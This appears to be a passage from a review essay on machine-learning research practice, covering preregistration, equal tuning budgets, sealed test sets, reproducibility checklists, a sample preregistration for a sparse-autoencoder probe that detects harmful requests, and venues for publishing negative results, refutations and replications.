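| Setting up its environment | 5 | Memory, tools, number of agents |
| Writing the prompt | 5 | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions |
| Designing the experiment | 3 | Tasks, number of answers collected |
| Processing the answers | 4 | What to do with refusals, when to retry |
| Analysing the results | 6 | Outcome measure, statistical test, exclusions |
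| Reporting | 3 | Which models to include, whether to mention pilot studies |

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The experiment had 2,430 versions, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people usually score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed anchoring and present them as proof that the effect is general.

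Some of this spread may reflect real differences between models and between questions. A question about a familiar quantity may leave less room for anchoring than one about an obscure quantity. Excluding outliers should not matter, but a difference between models can be a finding in itself. Vaccaro offers the experiment as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models anchor.

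Under Vaccaro's template, researchers record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt and the rule for handling refusals. If they plan to check that a result holds across several models, they name the models in advance and report the results for all of them. They also disclose their pilot work, such as trying fifteen prompts before choosing one. This disclosure is the best safeguard against researchers searching first and preregistering the winner, though it relies on their honesty. If an AI agent did the search, others could check the number of prompts tried against its logs.

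Horton and co-authors argue that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a result, so preregistration matters more. Low cost does increase that danger, but it also makes it easier for someone else to check the result. A sceptic could run all 2,430 versions for less than the cost of recruiting people for one psychology study. Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers would do this, and points out that shared code reproduces only the version the authors chose to publish.

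There is little evidence that the template would change results. Vaccaro cites three psychology studies as signs that preregistration leads to smaller effects and more null results. One of them, by Scheel and colleagues, concerns registered reports. Another, the comparison of 193 pairs of studies, found no significant difference in effect sizes or in the share of null results.

### Stating the tuning budget

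Authors can prevent a tuning asymmetry by giving every method the same number of tries, or at least reveal it by reporting how many tries each one got. Equal tuning takes more compute. A team that compares Reread with four baselines has to train 200 models if every method gets forty tries, instead of 44 if Reread gets forty and each baseline gets one. Reporting the number of tries takes almost no extra work, since the team already has the scores.

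The team can use those scores to draw the curve that Dodge and colleagues recommend, of expected best score against number of tries. Suppose it has tried *n* random settings and sorted the validation scores from lowest (*v*₁) to highest (*v*ₙ). To estimate what *k* tries would have found, it can take every possible group of *k* scores and average the best score in each group. The score *v*ᵢ is the best in a group when the other *k* − 1 members come from the *i* − 1 scores below it, so the average is

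E(best of *k*) = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ · C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Unlike the original estimator, this version has no bias when the tries are independent. Suppose five settings of Reread scored 74, 76, 78, 84 and 88, and five settings of the ordinary filter scored 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84:

| Tries | Reread | Ordinary filter |
|---|---|---|
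| 1 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| 2 | 83.6 | 83.0 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 83.5 |
| 4 | 87.2 | 83.8 |
| 5 | 88.0 | 84.0 |

Someone who can make only one try should use the ordinary filter, but a paper that compared only the best scores would hide this. It would also hide an unfair comparison. For example, giving Reread five tries and the filter only one would make a real lead of 4 points look like a lead of 6.

The table covers only the final search. If Reread's developers spent three months redesigning the method before they started counting, they tried many more versions than they report. AlgoPerf avoids part of this problem by having the organisers run the search. The re-run experiments on metric learning and optimisers show that equal tuning can erase a reported gain, but not that a disclosure rule would make authors tune their baselines better. Someone could study this by comparing papers published before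 and after a conference introduced such a rule.

### Test data that somebody else holds

A third party can keep the test answers secret. Hofman and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which an organiser publishes data for training and validation, teams send in their predictions, and the organiser scores them. Nobody can choose a model by its test score if the organiser reveals that score only once. If teams can submit repeatedly, they can keep the version that scored best by chance, so the organiser has to limit submissions.

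Such selection seems to do little damage in large public competitions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred contests on Kaggle. Contestants could see their scores on one set of data throughout each contest, while the organisers used a separate set for the final ranking. The two sets of scores mostly agreed, with little sign that contestants had tuned heavily to the visible scores. This is reassuring for tests with thousands of examples, but it is weaker evidence about a safety test with 100 harmful requests, where luck alone can move a score by several points.

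A sealed test doesn't prevent badly tuned baselines, because the organiser scores whatever models teams submit. Teams can also keep poor scores to themselves unless the organiser publishes every entry. For probes and sparse autoencoders, the organiser would have to keep the texts secret as well as the labels, since a team that has the texts can label them itself. The organiser would then have to run the submitted probes on the model's activations. That is feasible for a model that anyone can download, but for a company's private model the organiser would need access that companies seldom give.

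### Whether checklists change anything

Checklists require the least effort of any of these rules. One of the most thorough is REFORMS, which 19 researchers led by Sayash Kapoor published in 2024 for scientists who use machine learning. Its 32 questions, in eight groups, cover a study from its goals to how far its conclusions apply. A checklist can catch oversights, such as a missing margin of error, and help reviewers decide what to ask about. But authors usually fill it in when the paper is finished, too late to plan a better comparison.

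In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 responses to a checklist that language processing conferences introduced in 2020. They found that authors reported hyperparameters, validation scores and summary statistics more often after its introduction. Authors fill in the checklist themselves, so a tick doesn't prove that the information is in the paper. Papers with more "yes" answers also had a higher acceptance rate. Better papers may earn more ticks, but authors who notice the pattern have a reason to tick generously. Still, only 46% of the submissions claimed to release their code, so many authors were willing to answer "no".

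When Limitations sections became compulsory, nearly every paper complied, but authors moved towards admissions that don't threaten their results. Checklists could have the same problem. Researchers could test whether they do better by sampling papers that ticked "yes" for hyperparameters and looking for the settings in the text and code. Mukhtar and colleagues did much of this work for fault prediction, but they had no checklist to compare against.

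The wording of the question probably matters. Reread's developers could truthfully answer "yes" to "Did you report your hyperparameters?" by listing Reread's settings. To answer "How many settings did you try for each method?", they would have to give two numbers, 40 and 1, which would show readers that the methods were tuned unequally.

### A preregistration for one interpretability claim

Suppose a team believes that sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful requests when labelled examples are scarce. With thousands of training examples, DeepMind's ordinary probe left almost no room for improvement, so this team uses only 64. It posts this plan before anyone collects the test data:

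| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 64 labelled examples, a probe on 16 learned SAE features detects harmful requests better than an ordinary probe |
| Task | Tell 1,000 harmful requests from 1,000 harmless ones, using kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data |
| Test data | Another team collects the requests after the plan is public, keeps them, and runs the final probes once |
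| Measure | AUC, averaged over 20 random draws of the training examples |
| Simple baseline | Logistic regression on the raw activations, averaged over the whole text |
| Random control | The same kind of probe on an SAE with a frozen random decoder, trained otherwise on the same text for the same number of steps |
| Tuning budget | 40 settings for each of the three methods (four layers, ten penalty strengths), chosen on 64 validation examples |
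| Supported | The SAE probe leads both the baseline and the control by more than 0.02, with each 95% interval entirely above 0.02 |
| Failed | Either 95% interval lies entirely below 0.02 |
| Inconclusive | Anything else |

If the SAE probe beat the ordinary probe but only tied with the random control, the gain might come from choosing a few features, but it could not be credited to the features the SAE had learned. Each method can choose among four layers, which addresses the complaint that a single fixed layer is unfair to SAEs. Both probes read the whole text, so neither has the advantage of seeing more of it.

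The team chose 2,000 test requests because a smaller number could not settle the question. By Hanley and McNeil's standard approximation, if both probes have an AUC near 0.9 and their errors are moderately correlated (0.5), the difference between them has a margin of error of about ±0.014 from the test set alone. With 200 requests, the margin would be ±0.044, and even a lead of 0.05 would be inconclusive. The random draws of training examples widen the margin, so the team includes them when it calculates the interval.

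If the SAE probe led the ordinary probe by 0.004, with an interval from −0.012 to 0.020, the result would be inconclusive because the interval just reaches the 0.02 threshold. An interval from −0.012 to 0.018 would count as a failure, even though the SAE probe was slightly ahead, because a lead that small would not justify training the SAE. The 0.02 threshold is a judgment, and another team might reasonably pick 0.01, but it has to pick before it sees the result.

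The plan should also cover how the team may explain a loss. Before anyone runs the sealed test, the team checks that its SAE probe can distinguish English requests from French ones with an AUC of at least 0.95, and looks for a bug if it can't. Passing this check makes a gross coding error a much less likely explanation for a later loss. If the team still suspects that its SAE was trained on too few conversations, it can report this in the paper as an untested guess, or train a new SAE on conversations and preregister another test. That test would need new requests, because the team has already seen how its probes did on the old ones.

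## Publishing, refuting and replicating results

Most researchers who get a negative result have no preregistered plan and no journal that has promised to publish it, so they have to decide whether to write it up and then find somewhere to send it. In 2026 NeurIPS began requiring authors who submit to its main track to choose one of five contribution types. One of these, "Negative Results", is for papers that mainly help readers understand a negative result (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers fill in the same form for every type but apply its criteria differently.

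A category like this can give authors a better place to publish papers they would have written anyway, or persuade them to write up experiments they would otherwise have dropped. The second effect matters more if most failures never become papers. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites Franco and co-authors, who studied social science experiments and found that researchers had never written up about two thirds of their null results. If machine learning is similar, a venue that accepted every finished paper about a failure would still miss about two thirds of failures.

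### A high bar at NeurIPS

Under NeurIPS's reviewing guidelines (2026), a negative result has to meet a higher standard of significance and originality than an ordinary paper. Reread's developers would struggle with every criterion except clarity:

| Criterion | What a negative result needs | Reread's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | A proof, or careful experiments guided by reasoned conjectures | Its developers don't know why it lost |
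| Significance | A change in how researchers approach an important question | Few people were planning to read requests twice |
| Originality | A conflict with a widely held belief | Nobody outside the group expected it to work |

Authors don't have to offer a remedy for the failure they report. But a disappointing experiment isn't enough, and the finding can't be something readers already know. The guidelines give an example of a result that is correct and important but unsurprising: a proof that a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a straight line, can't reproduce a curved boundary.

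NeurIPS names two papers as models for the category. Kleinberg and co-authors proved that a risk score generally can't satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. Zhang and co-authors showed that, contrary to common belief, the reasons simpler models do well on new data are not enough to explain why neural networks do. Those reasons are that the model can fit only a limited range of patterns or that training penalises complexity. Both papers came out years before the category existed, so surprising general findings like these could already be published without it.

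The demand for deeper analysis makes sense for surprising failures, because they are more likely to be false alarms. Suppose again that a working method fails a test with probability 0.2 and a useless one with probability 0.8. If researchers had good reason to give a popular method a 90% chance of working, one failure should lower that only to 69%. If they had given an obscure method a 20% chance, one failure should lower it to 6%. The obscure method's failure needs less checking, but the originality rule keeps it from being published.

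NeurIPS can't review a paper about every failed method. Its main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

NeurIPS does not seem to have published 2026 submission or acceptance numbers for each type of paper. Those numbers would also leave out negative results in the separate track for evaluations and datasets, where NeurIPS would place a paper on the failings of medical AI. Nor would they show how many of the papers were written because the category exists, though the organisers could find that out by asking authors whether they would have written the paper without it.

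### Workshops for failures

Workshops, the smaller meetings held alongside big conferences, have less strict requirements. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (2026) scheduled its seventh edition for October 2026 at EMNLP. It takes papers of up to four pages. A paper about a technique that didn't work qualifies if many practitioners would think the technique reasonable to try and the paper offers an explanation or hypothesis for the failure.

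Reread might qualify under the call for papers. But authors don't have to test their explanation for a negative result, so "our network saw too little code" would be enough. The organisers could discourage untested explanations by asking authors to say which ones they had tested.

Most of the other twelve kinds of paper on the workshop's list concern existing work. They include ablations showing that a component contributes something different from what its inventors reported, trivial baselines that do suspiciously well, and published results that change with the hardware or the random starting point. Authors can also submit a paper that another venue rejected, along with the old reviews, so the organizers evidently expect some papers to be already written. The short format may still attract new papers by making them less work to write.

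For 2026, the organisers planned to have each accepted paper's authors name the work that first reported the positive result, and to hold joint discussions with that work's authors. This could bring a correction to the people who most need it, but it would do little for Reread, which has no earlier positive result to correct.

The other well-known series, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", covers unexpected negative results across machine learning. Karl and colleagues noted that it was still running at NeurIPS in 2023, when its theme was the failures of foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Workshop organisers compete for places each year, and NeurIPS accepted only 102 of 454 valid proposals for 2026, so a series can easily miss a year.

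Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers use the papers from either series. Citations would be a poor measure, because someone who reads about a failure and drops the same idea usually has no paper to cite it in. Karl and colleagues mention an online journal devoted to negative results in language processing and machine learning that had seen little activity in recent years. This is some evidence that a venue alone doesn't produce papers, but a small journal with little prestige might have struggled whatever it published.

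### A track for refutations

In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that conferences should give criticism of published papers the same prestige as the papers themselves. They point out that reviewers have only a few weeks to find a flaw, and that the largest conferences generally have no way to correct or withdraw a paper after accepting it.

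One of their examples is a paper that won an award at the ICML conference in 2022. It claimed that researchers could protect people's privacy by condensing a dataset into a small synthetic one and training on that. Carlini and co-authors replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that a widely used older method was better. They also found that the paper's proof relied on an assumption stronger than its conclusion.

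Another example is model collapse, the prediction that generative models will quickly get worse as they train on earlier models' output. Critics pointed out that the experiments behind the prediction trained each new model only on the output of the one before. When the critics mixed real data with the synthetic data, the models got little or no worse. The original results followed from that setup, so reproducing them would not have exposed the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore prefer the word "refutations" to "reproducibility".

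The proposal cites critiques by several of its own authors, including work on model collapse. They know from experience how hard such papers are to publish, but they would also benefit from the track. They chose their examples to make a case, so these don't show how many published papers are wrong.

A researcher named Jordan found that the inventors of a new optimiser had compared it with a badly tuned baseline. Jordan described the problem on Twitter but never wrote it up, explaining that the research community would not value such a publication. A prestigious track for such papers might have changed that decision. This is one person's account, but researchers who re-run experiments keep finding baselines that were tuned less carefully than the new method.

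One objection is that main tracks already publish good refutations, such as Santurkar and colleagues' paper on batch normalization and an award-winning paper by Agarwal and co-authors that questioned progress in reinforcement learning. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers are harder to get through review, because reviewers often don't care about the criticised work or have ties to it. They compare their proposal with the datasets track that NeurIPS created when it decided that authors had too little incentive to work on datasets.

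Critics also fear the track would encourage hostility, such as nitpicking or campaigns against well-known researchers. Schaeffer and colleagues would reject submissions that raise only minor points or complain only about credit, and would let the criticised authors respond. The rule about credit might exclude one of their own examples, in which Orabona, a co-author of the proposal, argued that an award-winning paper's main result was eight years old.

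Refutations can be wrong too. One group reported that a defence against manipulated images was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest strict standards for refutations and perhaps several rounds of discussion with the original authors.

That would take a lot of reviewing, and they acknowledge that submissions have grown much faster than the supply of qualified reviewers. They don't estimate how many reviewers the track would need. A good refutation could save some reviewing later if it stops people from submitting papers that build on the flawed one.

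No major conference seems to have adopted the track by December 2026. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* website (2026) lists a Call for Reproducibility, but reproducing results is only part of what Schaeffer and colleagues propose, as the model collapse example shows.

### Replication programmes

Machine learning has had organised replication since 2018, when the ICLR conference held a Reproducibility Challenge that later grew into a separate conference. In 2020, the ML Retrospectives series invited authors to correct their earlier papers. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) invites reproductions and gives them a certificate. Schaeffer and colleagues report that one author who submitted a critical study there still had to argue hard against indifferent reviewers. NeurIPS planned to present 64 TMLR papers at its December 2026 conference, so work in the journal can reach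 a large audience.

Replications are also subject to selection if editors find failed ones more interesting than successful ones. Replication Research, a journal that isn't specific to machine learning, says on its *Submissions* page that authors who reanalyse existing data can ask for results-blind review, in which reviewers judge the work without seeing its results. This applies the main idea of registered reports to studies that are already finished. It limits selection by reviewers but not by authors, who know the result before they decide whether to submit.

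A journal can also judge every paper on correctness, without a special category for negative results. In October 2026 the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) began accepting submissions year-round and said it would keep focusing on technical correctness. In principle, a careful report of a failed method should qualify for publication there.

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* proposes a team to replicate empirical safety papers, which its author says nobody had done systematically. The author had applied for funding, but no results seem to have appeared. According to the plan, researchers agree that some safety work is misleading but disagree about which work. A team could avoid this disagreement by choosing papers at random, which would also give the first estimate of how often safety papers use weak baselines.

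Replication, like refutation, starts from a published claim, so nobody can replicate a failure that researchers didn't report. The prospect of replication could still change what they report. If Reread's developers expected someone else to tune the ordinary filter properly later, they would have a reason to do it themselves. Nobody seems to have measured whether replication programmes have this effect.

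### The Alignment Journal

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on October 22 that *The Alignment Journal*, a journal for safety researchers, was open for submissions. In a post about its scope, the journal wrote, "Negative results are in scope and we would like more of them."

The negative results it lists are mostly theoretical: impossibility proofs, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea where the authors can state why they failed. A submission should make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors will normally reject without review interpretability papers that only describe what researchers found in a model, and papers on training techniques judged mainly by performance.

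The journal would almost certainly decline a paper on Reread. To be accepted, a comparison of SAE probes with ordinary ones would need to support a more general claim, for example about when a small set of learned features can replace the full activations. The journal welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in leading AI systems, but most papers on failed detectors, filters and probes will have to be published elsewhere.

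The Alignment Journal's rules may do more to reveal negative results inside the papers it accepts. Authors must state caveats as prominently as their seriousness warrants, in the abstract if necessary. A reviewer also writes a public summary of each accepted paper, including its weaknesses. If Reread lost on code requests, readers could learn that from the caveats or the summary. Under the journal's tentative plans, however, authors who can't get a summary changed may withdraw the paper, and readers then see neither the paper nor the criticism.

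The plans mention paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, with more for speed and quality. In late 2026, the Alignment Journal's website listed four papers under review, with three of nine reviewer places filled. One paper reviews the limitations of methods for controlling superintelligent AI, and another gives conditions under which training an AI on an imperfect stand-in for human values ends in catastrophe. None of the four summaries describes a failed experiment. The journal opened only recently, and four papers are too few to judge it by.

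### Failures for machines to read

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues that publishing ordinary failures makes sense now because language models can read them. No researcher has time to read thousands of reports on methods that didn't work. The next group with Reread's idea could use a model to search them all and find out that someone has already tried it.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn from failures. The paper cites work by Toniato and co-authors in which a language model's predictions became more accurate after failed chemical reactions were added to its training data. But a record of a chemical reaction has a standard form and a fairly clear outcome, whereas a report that Reread performed worse may reflect a bad idea, a bug or a poor choice of settings.

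The paper recognises this problem and sorts failures into three types: flawed methods, sound experiments with negative results, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two occurred. This classification is untested, but many machine learning failures probably belong to the third type, at least until somebody does the kind of audit that Aliyev and Rustamov did.

A machine reader could also be misled by the number of reports. Suppose it finds three groups that tried rereading and failed. As in the earlier example, the method had an even chance of working beforehand, and each test had a 0.25 chance of a bug that makes even a working method fail with probability 0.8. If the bugs are independent, three failures should lower belief in rereading to 0.08. But the groups may have used the same software, as many users of DeepSpeed did, so that either all three have the bug or none does. The chance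 that a working method fails all three tests is then

0.75 × 0.2³ + 0.25 × 0.8³ = 0.134

against 0.8³ = 0.512 for a useless one. Belief should fall only to 0.134 / (0.134 + 0.512), or about 0.21. To tell the two situations apart, the machine would need to know which software and version each group used, so a useful record of failures has to include such details.

The paper proposes an experiment to test whether records of failures help. Language models would predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, with or without information about related successes and failures. The paper predicts that seeing only successes will make the models less accurate, and that failures will help most when somebody has classified their causes. Nobody appears to have run the experiment yet. The design doesn't require the trials to have ended after the models were trained, so a model might remember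 some of the outcomes.

Reducing the effort of reading negative results doesn't give researchers a reason to write them up. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't solve this incentive problem, and that the pressure on researchers will remain unless hiring and promotion committees give credit for reports of failure. AI agents could reduce the work of writing, since they already keep logs and can draft a report in minutes. That might change which experiments get reported more than any new venue would, but it could also produce a flood of careless reports, which the paper warns might be worse than no reports at all. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied wrote honest negative papers, but the evidence in them was weak.

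### Informal notes and reviewed papers

Researchers can already publish any failure on a blog or forum the day the experiment ends, at any length, including the dead ends that wouldn't fit into a four-page workshop paper. This option has changed what gets reported in at least one case. Google DeepMind's team doubted that its SAE results would make a good paper, so without informal notes the results might have stayed inside the company.

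Nobody has to check a note, however. The Alignment Journal's founders say reviewed papers aren't necessarily well checked either, because conference reviewers are often rushed and weakly motivated. The founders have an interest in criticizing the alternatives to their journal, but Schaeffer and colleagues make similar complaints.

Publishing quickly can also mislead readers. Anyone who read Kantamneni and Engels's early post on SAE probes but not the paper that reversed its judgment was left with the wrong conclusion.

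Informal corrections are also easy to miss. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers. The Doc2Vec paper has almost 14,000 citations, and one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. Nothing attached to the paper mentions this, so readers have to piece it together from comments scattered across the internet.
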